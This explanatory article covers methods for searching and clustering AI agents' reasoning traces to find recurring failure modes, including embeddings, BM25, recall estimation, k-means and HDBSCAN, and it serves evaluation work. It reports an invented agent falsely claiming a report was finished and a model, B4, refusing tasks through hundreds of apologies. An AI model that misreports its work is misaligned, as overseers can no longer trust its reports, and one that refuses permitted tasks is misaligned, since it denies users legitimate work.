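# Searching and clustering AI agents' reasoning traces to find recurring failures

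## Agent runs, reasoning traces and embeddings

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes text, and a program carries out any action the text requests, such as opening a file or running a command, then returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trace is the stored record of a run. A trace contains the instructions, the actions and their results, and often reasoning text, in which the model writes out its thinking before it acts. Companies that build agents and institutes that test them now hold thousands of traces. To find mistakes that agents make repeatedly, they search the traces for passages that match a description, and they cluster passages, or group them by similarity.

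Many groups use different terms for runs and traces. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript" or "trajectory". In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use the term "log" and include timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The program around the model is called the scaffold, or harness, and any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together.

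### A run that leaves no report

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to add up the amounts in sales.csv and save the total in report.txt. This request is the instruction. The model first writes that it needs to see the amounts before it can add them, which is reasoning text (researchers also call it chain of thought). It then issues a tool call, a structured request to open sales.csv, and the scaffold returns the amounts 120, 80 and 50 as the tool result. In more reasoning text, the model writes that the amounts add up to 250 and that it should write report.txt next. It never issues the tool call to write the file, but its closing message to the user gives the total as 250 and describes the report as finished.

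The outcome of a run is the state of the world when it ends, whatever the agent claims in its closing message. Here, the outcome is that the folder contains no report.txt. Anthropic draws the same distinction using an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

Real traces have a little more structure than this. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of agents on cybersecurity tasks, each message from the model has up to three fields: hidden reasoning, visible "commentary", and a tool call. The last message of the invented run would be commentary with no tool call. The institute's scaffold answers such messages with an automatic prompt to continue, so the agent would have had another chance to save the file. It would not have been especially likely to do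 so, though, because the scaffold feeds earlier messages back to the model without their reasoning. The model would have seen its claim that the report was finished but not its plan to write it.

### Outcome, error and failure mode

The missing file is an outcome. The error is what went wrong at a particular step, in this case that the model stopped before writing the file. A failure mode is an error, described in words, that recurs across runs and that a reader can tell apart from similar errors. Stopping before writing is a failure mode if agents do it in many runs, on other tasks and with other files. A reader can establish the outcome from one trace, and with careful reading the error, but needs traces from many runs to establish a failure mode.

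People easily confuse these, partly because different errors can lead to the same outcome. A second agent might write report.txt to the wrong folder. A third might try to write it, get a "permission denied" message and give up. All three runs end with no file where the user wanted one, so an analyst who groups runs by outcome will put them together. A reminder to save the file before finishing might help the first agent but would not help the other two.

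An error also need not spoil the outcome. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models in three scaffolds, and 1,184 of them failed. Of the 610 that succeeded, 71% had recovered from at least one error on the way. (Zhao and colleagues use "failure" for the final outcome and "error" for the bad step, so their "failure" is not a failure mode.)

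Failed runs tended to go wrong early. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, each consisting of one piece of reasoning and one action. The median decisive error, the one that settled the result, came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a code repository. The command had no effect and printed no output, but the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. At step 23, a command finally returned a message that there was no repository there, but someone who read only the end of the trace would miss the mistake 21 steps earlier that caused it.

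People label the decisive error in hindsight, after seeing the whole run. Two annotators labelled the failed runs independently, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels). This suggests that the labels are consistent, but it doesn't show how broad a failure mode should be. The largest of the study's nine error types is the "false premise", an unverified assumption about the task or the computer, which accounts for 30.7% of decisive errors. In one case, an agent saw that the program `sudo`, which grants administrator rights, was missing, concluded that it lacked permission, and set up the user's shared directory in the wrong place. A category that wide is useful for describing what agents are bad at in general, but an engineer who wants to repair something will probably need a narrower one. The missing-report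 run would fit under "specification neglect" (14.9%), where an agent ignores or forgets a stated requirement, but "stopped before saving" is closer to something an engineer could fix.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Evaluators usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks or attempts with the right outcome. According to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. The reasons for failure can change how a pass rate should be interpreted.

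The clearest case comes from the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity study, which gathered 6,390 runs from nine models, each making ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. In about 30% of the runs of one model, labelled B4, the trace was around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those traces were some variant of an apology and a refusal. B4 typically entered the refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A scorer records each of these runs as a failure to solve the task. The institute sensibly concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve tasks that the model had not attempted.

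Sometimes the fault is in the test. Transluce, a research group that makes a tool for analysing traces, found that agents on a benchmark called InterCode were calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing the packages raised the solve rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%. The figure comes from the tool's makers, but it is a good kind of evidence because they tested the suspected cause by changing it. A scorer can also fail a good run. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

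Pass rates depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In the Terminal-Bench runs, GPT-5 passed 34% of tasks in one scaffold and 45% in another. These rates don't show which errors the better scaffold prevented.

### Why nobody reads everything

The cause of a failure is often in the trace, and reading the trace works well for a handful of runs. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts not to skip this step, but they call reading every trace in a large dataset impractical. Many of the 6,390 cybersecurity traces are longer than 10,000 words. If each were 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read them all once.

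Reading a random sample is the usual compromise. It is a reasonable way to learn about common errors, but it often misses rare ones. Suppose a failure mode occurs in 1% of those runs, or about 64 of them. A sample of 50 traces has about a 60% chance of containing no instance of it (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Even if one instance turns up, the reader has no reason yet to think it recurs.

Having a model do part of the reading helps, but it does not remove the human labour. Zhao and colleagues judged that annotating their 63,000 steps by hand alone would cost too much, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each complete trace and decided every label.

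Individual traces have grown longer. In 2025, Transluce reported that a single trace could reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. They note that other evaluations have reached billions of tokens. Runs this large are so expensive that evaluators can afford few repetitions, which makes it hard to show that an error recurs, however well they understand the run in which it appeared.

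### Raw reasoning and summaries

The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that reasoning text is ordinary text that the model writes before its final answer, and that special markers let a program route it into a separate stream. Depending on what happens to that stream, an analyst may be able to study the raw reasoning text, which the model wrote, or only a reasoning summary, which is a shorter account that the provider supplies in its place.

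Customers of the leading commercial models can see at most a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, by default return an empty field alongside an encrypted copy that the customer cannot read. Analysts will therefore find no readable reasoning in those runs unless their team requested summaries at the time. OpenAI also provides summaries on request and withholds the raw tokens but reports their number, according to *Reasoning models*, its documentation for models up to GPT-5.5. In the documentation's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (about 86%) are reasoning that the customer cannot see. The Gemini models return what Google's *Gemini thinking* calls "thought summaries".

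The raw reasoning text is available to the company that runs a closed model and to anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its own open-weight models, OpenAI asks hosting services to return the raw text unless the customer declines it. An outside analyst of a commercial agent usually has only the tool calls, the tool results, the visible commentary and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

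In the case of the missing report, the model wrote in its raw reasoning that it would save the file next. A summary might keep that clause, or might include only that the model read three amounts and added them. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, and perhaps they do, but a one-line intention is easy to drop from a long piece of reasoning. Without it, an analyst cannot distinguish an agent that planned to save the file and stopped from one that missed the requirement. Summaries may also resemble one another more than the underlying reasoning does, because a single model wrote them all. Even the raw text may be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out what produced the action.

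### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Two agents that make the same mistake rarely describe it in the same words. One may write that the total is ready and the report comes next, another that the sum is done but the file still needs writing. A program that compares words would find little in common between them. Embeddings make it possible to compare meanings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a piece of text. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name, so the lists are informative only when compared with each other.

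The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying each number in **a** by the number in the same position in **b** and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, with a score of 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

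Three invented vectors, far shorter than real ones, are enough to work through it.

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| **a**: "The total is ready and I will save the report next." | (2, 2, 1) |
| **b**: "Sum done, the file still needs writing." | (2, 1, 2) |
| **c**: "The server refused the connection." | (1, −2, 2) |

The length of **a** is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and the other two also have length 3, so every denominator is 9.

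- **a** and **b**: (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / 9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.
- **a** and **c**: (2×1 + 2×(−2) + 1×2) / 9 = 0/9 = 0.
- **b** and **c**: (2×1 + 1×(−2) + 2×2) / 9 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

The two sentences about an unwritten report are close together, and the sentence about the server is further away. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. Doubling every number in **a** would not change it, because the dot product and the length of **a** would both double. A score of 0.89 has no fixed meaning, because one embedding model may give unrelated texts scores that another gives only to near-paraphrases. A threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

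The missing-report run shows a more basic limit. An agent that did save its report may well have written sentence **a** too, just before it made the tool call. The two sentences would get the same embedding and a similarity of exactly 1, although one run failed and the other succeeded. The failed run lacks a call to write the file, and no sentence in the trace describes that omission. To find it, an analyst has to check whether such a call follows the plan.

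## Preparing traces and searching them

Before searching for runs like the one with the missing report, an analyst must choose what each vector represents. It can be a whole trace, a window of text, a single step, a model-written summary, or a diagnosis of the error. This choice largely determines which runs are close together.

### What to embed

Most of the words in a trace are about the task. An agent may write 10,000 words about a sales spreadsheet and only 20 about saving the report, so a vector for the whole trace will mostly reflect spreadsheets.

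Summaries have the same problem. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarize coding agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each summary had four fields: the goal, the context the agent explored, its edits and its overall path. On average, a summary had a cosine similarity of 0.714 to the description of its own task, 0.473 higher than to the description of a random task.

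They also compared runs on the same task, using a distance of 1 minus the cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.143 between two runs that passed, 0.163 between two that failed, and 0.158 between a pass and a fail. If the summaries separated success from failure, the mixed pairs would be much further apart than the average of the other two figures, which is 0.153. They were only 0.005 further apart. The fields differ in what they bring together:

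| Text embedded | Similarity to task description | Similarity to submitted code | Extra distance between a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.005 |
| Goal | 0.776 | 0.532 | 0.003 |
| Context explored | 0.502 | 0.533 | 0.010 |
| Edits | 0.530 | 0.670 | 0.020 |
| Path | 0.468 | 0.441 | 0.013 |
| Submitted code itself | – | – | 0.033 |

The summarising model had instructions to describe actions without judging whether they were correct, so this result is partly by design. Pass or fail is also a less specific label than a failure mode. Still, an analyst who searches summaries like these can expect the top results to match the query's task more than its mistake. Searching the edits or the submitted code works a little better, probably because coding mistakes show up there.

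A vector for a single step reflects the agent's wording and immediate action, so two steps that open a CSV file will be close together whatever the agents were trying to achieve. *Divergent Paths* (2026) gives a separate vector to each action and each result, on the hypothesis that these carry most of the information about whether a run will succeed. That may be right for predicting outcomes, but the agent with the missing report took no wrong action, and the only sign of its plan to save the file is in the reasoning text. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its open-source analysis tool, treats whether to examine user messages, reasoning or tool calls as an early design decision.

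A summary can also leave out details on purpose. In *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, Krishnan (2025) searched 78 traces of an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. One version of each trace listed the raw actions. Another was a GPT-5 summary that left out the names of objects, so that heating a plate and heating an apple both became "heat item". Krishnan scored the searches by mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant trace comes at the top of the list. On 18 queries about familiar objects, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.756 for actions and 0.754 for summaries. On 18 queries about objects that did not occur in the collection, the score fell to 0.488 for actions but only to 0.671 for summaries.

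This is what an analyst wants when looking for the same mistake made on different files, but the evidence is weak. The test was small and used one small embedding model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Duan and colleagues also used), and GPT-5 labelled the results as relevant or not. When people judged 200 results, their labels agreed with GPT-5's only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.178).

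An analyst can group errors with the same cause by embedding a diagnosis of each failed trace. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each failed trace and writes down what went wrong, at what stage, what triggered it, and what the agent should have done. The diagnosis for an agent that analyses data but never exports a CSV file is then close to the diagnosis for one that queries a database but never exports a JSON file. An agent that tried to write the file and failed needs a different correction, so its diagnosis should be further away. However, a model has to read every failed trace before the search begins, and any mistake it makes about the cause carries over into the embedding.

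Single steps are probably the best default for a first search. They keep the file names and error messages that summaries tend to drop, and each result points to a specific place in a trace that a person can read.

### Splitting long traces

Embedding models accept a limited amount of text, from a few hundred tokens for small, older models to tens of thousands for large, recent ones. Some programs discard anything beyond the limit without warning, leaving only a trace's instructions and perhaps its first few steps. That opening is nearly identical across runs on the same task. The run of almost 13 million tokens that Pilditch and colleagues describe would have to be split into about 1,600 pieces for a model with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

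Texts would still need splitting if the limit were larger, because a single vector would then have to represent every topic in the text. Suppose a text's vector is the sum of its topics' vectors, which are equally long and at right angles to one another. A query that matches one topic perfectly then has a cosine similarity of 1/√m to a text with m topics. In the earlier table, sentence **a** was about an unwritten report and sentence **c** about a server. Their sum is (3, 0, 3), and its similarity to **a** is 9 / (3 × √18), or about 0.71. With 25 topics the similarity is 0.2, and many passages only loosely related to the query could outrank the match. Real models don't simply add vectors, but the vector for a text on many topics loses detail in a similar way.

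Some researchers split a trace into pieces, embed each piece and then combine the vectors. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) gives each step a vector of 768 numbers, then describes the run by five such vectors: the average, the standard deviation (how much the steps vary), and the first, middle and last steps. This makes runs of different lengths easy to compare, but in a run of 200 steps, one bad step contributes only 0.5% of the average. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so an agent that tests its code and then changes it looks like one that changes its code and then tests it. The vectors for the first, middle and last steps restore only a little of the order. An alternative in the same paper keeps all the step vectors in order, but this makes runs harder to compare.

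Krishnan argues that many embedding models also lose information about order, because they average the vectors of individual tokens. Some of that information survives, since the model first adjusts each token's vector for its position and neighbours. Krishnan's experiments don't measure how much survives.

Splitting a trace between steps is usually better than splitting it every 500 words, which can separate a tool call from its result. Overlapping the pieces also helps. If each piece covers two consecutive steps, the plan to save the report is embedded together with the agent's next step, which is a call to write the file in a successful run and the closing message in the failed run. The two pieces therefore get different vectors, whereas the plan embedded alone would get the same vector in both runs.

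Windows work badly when the cause is far from the symptom. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crash at step 50 caused by a wrong parameter at step 5. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs, visible trouble typically came well after the decisive error, so a window of five steps would often contain one without the other. Chang and colleagues work out which parts of the agent depend on which, then follow those dependencies back from the visible error and keep only the steps that could have influenced it. They used the result to rewrite an agent's instructions, which raised its success rate on a set of software verification tasks from 42.5% to 58.5%. The improvement is only indirect evidence about search, because their system also selected which traces to learn from.

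*AgentSM* (2026), a system that reuses old traces to answer questions about databases, uses a small language model to divide each trace into sections with descriptive headings. Searches can match these headings when the raw text is mostly code and output, but the headings add another model's interpretation of the trace.

Whatever the unit, it is worth removing text that repeats across runs, such as standard instructions and tool descriptions, because it makes unrelated pieces look alike. Each piece should keep a label with its run, position and type.

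### An embedding search from start to finish

Suppose an analyst wants to find agents that planned to save a file and stopped.

1. **Split.** A program divides each trace into steps, or into overlapping pairs of steps, and labels them.
2. **Embed.** The embedding model turns each piece into a vector.
3. **Index.** The program stores the vectors so that it can compare them quickly. The 63,000 steps in Zhao and colleagues' data, at 768 numbers each and four bytes per number, would take up about 194 megabytes, so an ordinary laptop could compare a query with all of them. For many millions of vectors, programs use approximate indexes that skip most comparisons and occasionally miss a close match.
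4. **Embed the query.** The same model turns the analyst's query into a vector. Vectors from different models are not comparable.
5. **Rank.** The program calculates the cosine similarity between the query and each piece and sorts the pieces from highest to lowest.
6. **Read.** The analyst opens the top results in their traces, reads the steps around them, and marks which ones are real instances.

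A query is more likely to find a failure if it resembles what the agent would write at that point. An agent that forgets to save a file does not write that it forgot, so the query "The agent failed to save its output" may miss it. "I have the total and will write the report next" is closer to what the agent would write, but it will also return traces in which the agent went on to save the report, and the analyst has to weed these out. The analyst can often find better wording for a second query by reading the first results.

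### Exact words, patterns and combinations

An exact-word search is better than an embedding for finding a known file path or error message, because it returns every piece that contains the string and nothing else. A regular expression extends this to patterns. For example, `report\w*\.txt` matches both "report.txt" and "report_final.txt". These searches suit failures like the missing software packages that Transluce found on InterCode, because a computer reports a missing package in much the same words each time. They can still miss cases where the failure occurs but the text doesn't match the pattern.

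Exact search doesn't rank its results, so people often use BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. Rare words count for more. In a collection of 10,000 steps, a package name that occurs in 12 steps gets a weight of about 6.7, while "permission", if it occurs in 2,000, gets about 1.6. Each repetition of a word in a passage adds less to the score than the one before, and matches in long passages count for less.

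*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows the strengths of both methods. Its dataset, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. The 1,000 queries have the form "who likes apples?", and each has two correct answers. BM25 was close to perfect, while the embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100. Weller and colleagues then replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", in a version with only 46 profiles. BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, which left it behind the embedding models. The score of Qwen3, one of those models, dropped by 38.9%.

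Results were similar on Krishnan's household traces, where BM25 had the second-best score of six methods on familiar objects (0.815) but nearly the worst on new ones (0.469). Searching for an agent's intentions is usually like the synonym test, because agents phrase the same plan in many ways.

The two methods are easy to combine with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage a score of 1 / (60 + rank) in each list, where 60 is a conventional constant, and adds the scores. A passage ranked third by words and 40th by meaning scores 1/63 + 1/100, or about 0.026, while one ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores only 1/61, or about 0.016. Fusion therefore favours passages that both methods found, so it doesn't help much when only one of them could have found the failure. When part of the failure has fixed wording, filtering is often better. For example, an analyst interested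 in agents that give up too early could use a pattern to find every "permission denied", then rank the steps that follow by their similarity to "I cannot do this, so I will stop here".

### Negation and questions about causes

"I will delete the logs" and "I will not delete the logs" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embedding vectors tend to be close. This is a serious problem when searching reasoning text, because agents often consider an action and reject it. BM25 also separates the two sentences poorly, because "not" is so common that it gets little weight.

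*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) measured how negation affects search by adding documents with negated facts to five existing test collections. A search had to cover both the original and the negated facts in its first 20 results. On the RAG 2024 collection, a score that rewards new facts near the top of the list fell by 0.27 and 0.25 for two embedding models and by 0.13 for BM25. The share of facts covered fell by similar amounts for all three (0.24, 0.20 and 0.23). Some decline was inevitable because more facts had to fit into the same 20 places, and on another of the five collections the ranking score hardly changed. The results suggest that negation hurts embedding search more than word search, but they don't show that BM25 solves the problem.

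Rules can help detect negation. For agents' reasoning, a pattern could require "will not", "won't" or "should not" shortly before "delete", although it would miss "deleting these would be a mistake". *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), which searched for evidence for and against biomedical claims, applied a rule-based negation filter to candidates from an embedding search. That did worse overall than a version that gathered its candidates by word search.

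Negation in a query is a separate difficulty. A search for "permission errors not involving `sudo`" will still return `sudo` errors. *E-SENS* (2026) splits such a query into a wanted and an excluded part, then ranks documents lower if they resemble the excluded part. But it cannot distinguish a document mainly about the excluded thing from a good answer that mentions it in passing. Long traces contain many passing mentions, so it is probably safer to search for all permission errors and remove the unwanted ones afterwards.

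Queries about logic or causes are harder still. BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 real-world queries according to *QReason* (2026), tests whether a search can find documents whose relevance has to be inferred. For example, a programming question might match a document that uses the same logic in different code. The usual score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the first ten results put relevant documents on top. According to *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026), the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B averages 64.1 on a standard set of retrieval tests and 16.3 on BRIGHT. BM25 scores 14.5, as *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports, and several models designed for this kind of search score between about 24 and 29. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists one at 33.8. Specialised training seems to help a lot, but even the best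 of these scores is far below Qwen3-Embedding-4B's average on the standard tests.

Many failure modes call for this kind of inference. For the agent that built a website in the wrong directory, a search for "the agent assumed the command succeeded" has little to match, because the trace contains only a command, an empty result and a lot of work on the website. Intentions are also difficult to search for. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) describes OBLIQ-Bench, a benchmark with queries about stance, intent and irony, as an area where similarity search is known to fail. These benchmarks don't consist of agent traces, so the exact scores won't carry over, but there is little reason to expect better scores on traces. For both negation and causes, a sensible approach is to use search to collect candidates on the right topic, then have a person or a model read and judge them.

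### How many result sets a vector can represent

LIMIT's queries involve neither negation nor inference, yet embedding models failed on them. Weller and colleagues built the dataset to illustrate a mathematical limit. Suppose a collection has n documents, and that for every possible set of k documents there should be some query that returns exactly that set. Each document in the set must score higher than every document outside it by at least 2γ, where γ is a margin that the analyst chooses. The vectors, all of length 1, then need at least d numbers, where

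d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof compares two queries, p and q, that should return different sets. Some document A belongs only in the results for p, and some document B only in the results for q. Query p must score A above B by at least 2γ, and q must score B above A by at least 2γ. Both can hold only if the vectors p and q are at least 2γ apart. Each possible result set therefore needs its own query vector, at least 2γ from all the others, and a d-dimensional space has room for only a limited number of such vectors.

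With a margin γ of 0.1 and 10,000 documents, an embedding needs at least 33 numbers to return every possible set of 10 documents, 233 for sets of 100, 408 for sets of 200 and 1,354 for sets of 1,000. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 model produces 384 numbers, so it could not return every possible set of 200 steps out of 10,000 by that margin, however well its developers trained it. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers. The true requirement is higher than the formula's minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, with no text involved, they needed more than 18 numbers per vector to return every pair from 100 documents, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4.

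This limit does not explain the models' low scores on LIMIT, though. The same direct method fitted the 46-profile version in 12 dimensions, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed to solve it. The best model found fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its top two results. Training a model on similar examples barely helped, but training it on the test queries worked. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses.

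An analyst also doesn't need to retrieve every possible set of traces. Instances of one failure mode tend to have something in common, and a query can often describe it. The limit matters more for a query that joins unrelated things, such as runs in which the agent either refused the task or saved the file in the wrong folder. Two separate searches will usually work better there.

Other designs avoid the limit. A model that keeps a vector for each token did much better on LIMIT than the single-vector models, though it was far from solving the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it read all 46 profiles at once. Those profiles were short, and reading thousands of long traces this way would be expensive.

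### Estimating what a search missed

Reading a search's results shows how many are correct, but not how many instances the search missed. Suppose a search of 10,000 steps returns 200, and 150 of those are real instances of the failure. Precision, the share of returned steps that are real instances, is 150/200 = 0.75. Recall, the share of all real instances that the search returned, depends on how many are among the 9,800 steps that nobody has read.

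The analyst can estimate the search's recall by drawing a random sample of 500 from the 9,800 steps it did not return. Reading them by the same standard, the analyst finds 5 more instances, a rate of 1%. If that rate holds for all 9,800, the search found 150 instances and missed about 98, so its recall is 150 / (150 + 98), or about 0.60.

Five instances give only a rough estimate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for 5 in 500 runs from about 0.32% to 2.3%, so the search missed between 32 and 227 instances, and its recall could be between about 0.40 and 0.82. Finding 20 instances in a sample of 2,000 steps would narrow the recall range to roughly 0.50 to 0.71, but at two minutes a step, reading that sample takes 67 hours, compared with 17 for the sample of 500. Even if the sample of 500 contained no instances, the analyst could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below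 about 0.6%, which still allows for 59 missed instances and a recall of 0.72.

Uneven sampling can make better use of the same hours. Missed instances are probably more common just below the cut-off, so the analyst might draw 250 steps from the next 1,000 in the ranking and 250 from the remaining 8,800. Each instance found in the upper group then counts as 4, and each one found in the lower group counts as about 35. This works well if the lower group contains almost no instances, but finding even one there changes the estimate a lot. A word search can also find some instances that an embedding search missed, but it can't replace a random sample, because some instances will appear in neither search's results.

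These figures are for steps, and recall for runs may be quite different. Model B4 repeated its apology hundreds of times in a single trace, so a few such runs could contain most of the 150 instances while the search missed many runs in which the failure happened once. To estimate how many runs have a failure mode, an analyst should sample and count runs.

The estimate also depends on the reader's accuracy. UK AISI recommends checking a subset of results against a ground truth, with several annotators where the question is subjective. For recall, that subset must include steps the search did not return, where even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If a reader wrongly accepts one in every 200 irrelevant steps, a sample of 500 will contain two or three false instances. About half of the five instances in this example would then be false, and the true recall would be closer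 to 0.75.

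## Clustering traces by embedding

An analyst can search only for failures that somebody has already thought of, but clustering needs no query. A program groups the vectors by similarity, and the analyst reads each group to see whether its members share a mistake. If 40 agents announce a report that they never saved, the diagnoses of those runs may form a cluster even if nobody suspected the problem.

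As with search, the results depend on what the vectors represent. Clustering also requires choices that search doesn't, such as how many groups to form and what to do with a text that resembles no other. These choices strongly affect which failures look common.

### K-means

K-means is the simplest method in wide use. The analyst supplies the vectors and a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that lie close to the vectors around them. Its objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

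J = Σⱼ Σ ‖**x** − **m**ⱼ‖²

The inner sum covers every vector **x** in cluster j, and **m**ⱼ is the centre of that cluster, meaning the average of its members. In words, J is the total of the squared distances between the vectors and their own centres. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose k starting centres, often by picking k of the vectors at random.
2. Assign each vector to the nearest centre.
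3. Move each centre to the average of its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Steps 2 and 3 never raise J, so the process always stops, but it can stop at a poor answer. For example, six texts might have one-number embeddings of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30. With k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 10, the first pass produces {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 30}. The centres move to 2 and 17, no text changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with J = 256. The grouping {1, 2, 3, 10, 11} and {30} has a J of only 89.2, but the algorithm can't reach it from that start. Programs therefore run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

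The outlier at 30 keeps either grouping from being very useful to an analyst. K-means must put every text in a cluster, even one that belongs nowhere. An outlier either pulls a centre towards itself or takes up a whole cluster, which here forces 1 and 11 together. Setting k = 3 gives the natural grouping {1, 2, 3}, {10, 11} and {30}, and J drops to 2.5. But J can't be used on its own to choose k, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as k rises and reaches 0 when every text has its own cluster.

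Embeddings usually have length 1 before clustering. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos(**a**, **b**), so closer vectors have higher cosine similarity.

K-means is particularly bad at isolating rare failures. Suppose 12 runs share a rare failure, and their diagnoses lie close together at a distance of 1 from the centre of a cluster with 5,000 other diagnoses. Giving the 12 their own centre would lower J by about 12. Splitting the other 5,000 in two would lower J by 50, even if each squared distance fell by only 0.01. An extra cluster will therefore tend to split the 5,000 and leave the 12 in one of the halves.

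### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander, looks for regions where vectors are dense and leaves the remaining vectors out of every cluster. The analyst chooses the smallest group that counts as a cluster, and the algorithm works out how many clusters there are. The documentation of hdbscan, a software library for running it, describes five steps:

1. **Spread out the sparse regions.** The core distance of a vector is the distance to its kth-nearest neighbour, where k is now a number of neighbours and has nothing to do with the number of clusters. The algorithm replaces the distance between **a** and **b** with the largest of three numbers: the core distance of **a**, the core distance of **b**, and the original distance.
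2. **Link the vectors.** It joins all the vectors into one tree, using the links with the smallest total distance.
3. **Build a hierarchy.** Removing the links one by one, longest first, breaks the tree into smaller and smaller groups.
4. **Condense the hierarchy.** If a group splits and one part is below the minimum size, the algorithm treats that part as texts dropping out of the cluster. If both parts are large enough, they become new clusters.
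5. **Select clusters.** It keeps the clusters that hold together over the widest range of distances.

The first step is meant to stop a few stray texts from joining two clusters into one. Suppose two stray diagnoses are 0.1 apart, but each is 0.6 from its fifth-nearest neighbour. With k = 5, their new distance is 0.6. Two diagnoses that are also 0.1 apart, but in a dense cluster where each has five neighbours within 0.1, stay 0.1 apart. A chain of strays therefore splits before the clusters do.

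In the last step, the algorithm uses λ = 1/distance to measure how long each cluster lasts. A cluster's stability is the sum, over its members, of the λ at which each member leaves minus the λ at which the cluster formed. Suppose 20 texts separate from the rest at a distance of 0.5 (λ = 2) and split into two groups of 10 at 0.4 (λ = 2.5), and both groups hold together until 0.2 (λ = 5). The large cluster's stability is 20 × 0.5 = 10. Each small cluster's is 10 × 2.5 = 25, so the algorithm keeps the two small ones. This selection method, called "excess of mass", is the default, according to hdbscan's *API Reference*. The library can also keep only the smallest clusters at the tips of the hierarchy, which gives narrower groups.

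Texts outside the selected clusters get the label −1, for noise. This is less misleading than k-means, which assigns every text to a cluster, but texts labeled as noise can still be important. If the minimum cluster size is 5, a serious failure that happened four times is labeled as noise. HDBSCAN's first step also pushes a small, tight group apart if it has fewer members than k requires. Analysts should therefore read a sample of the noise as well as the clusters.

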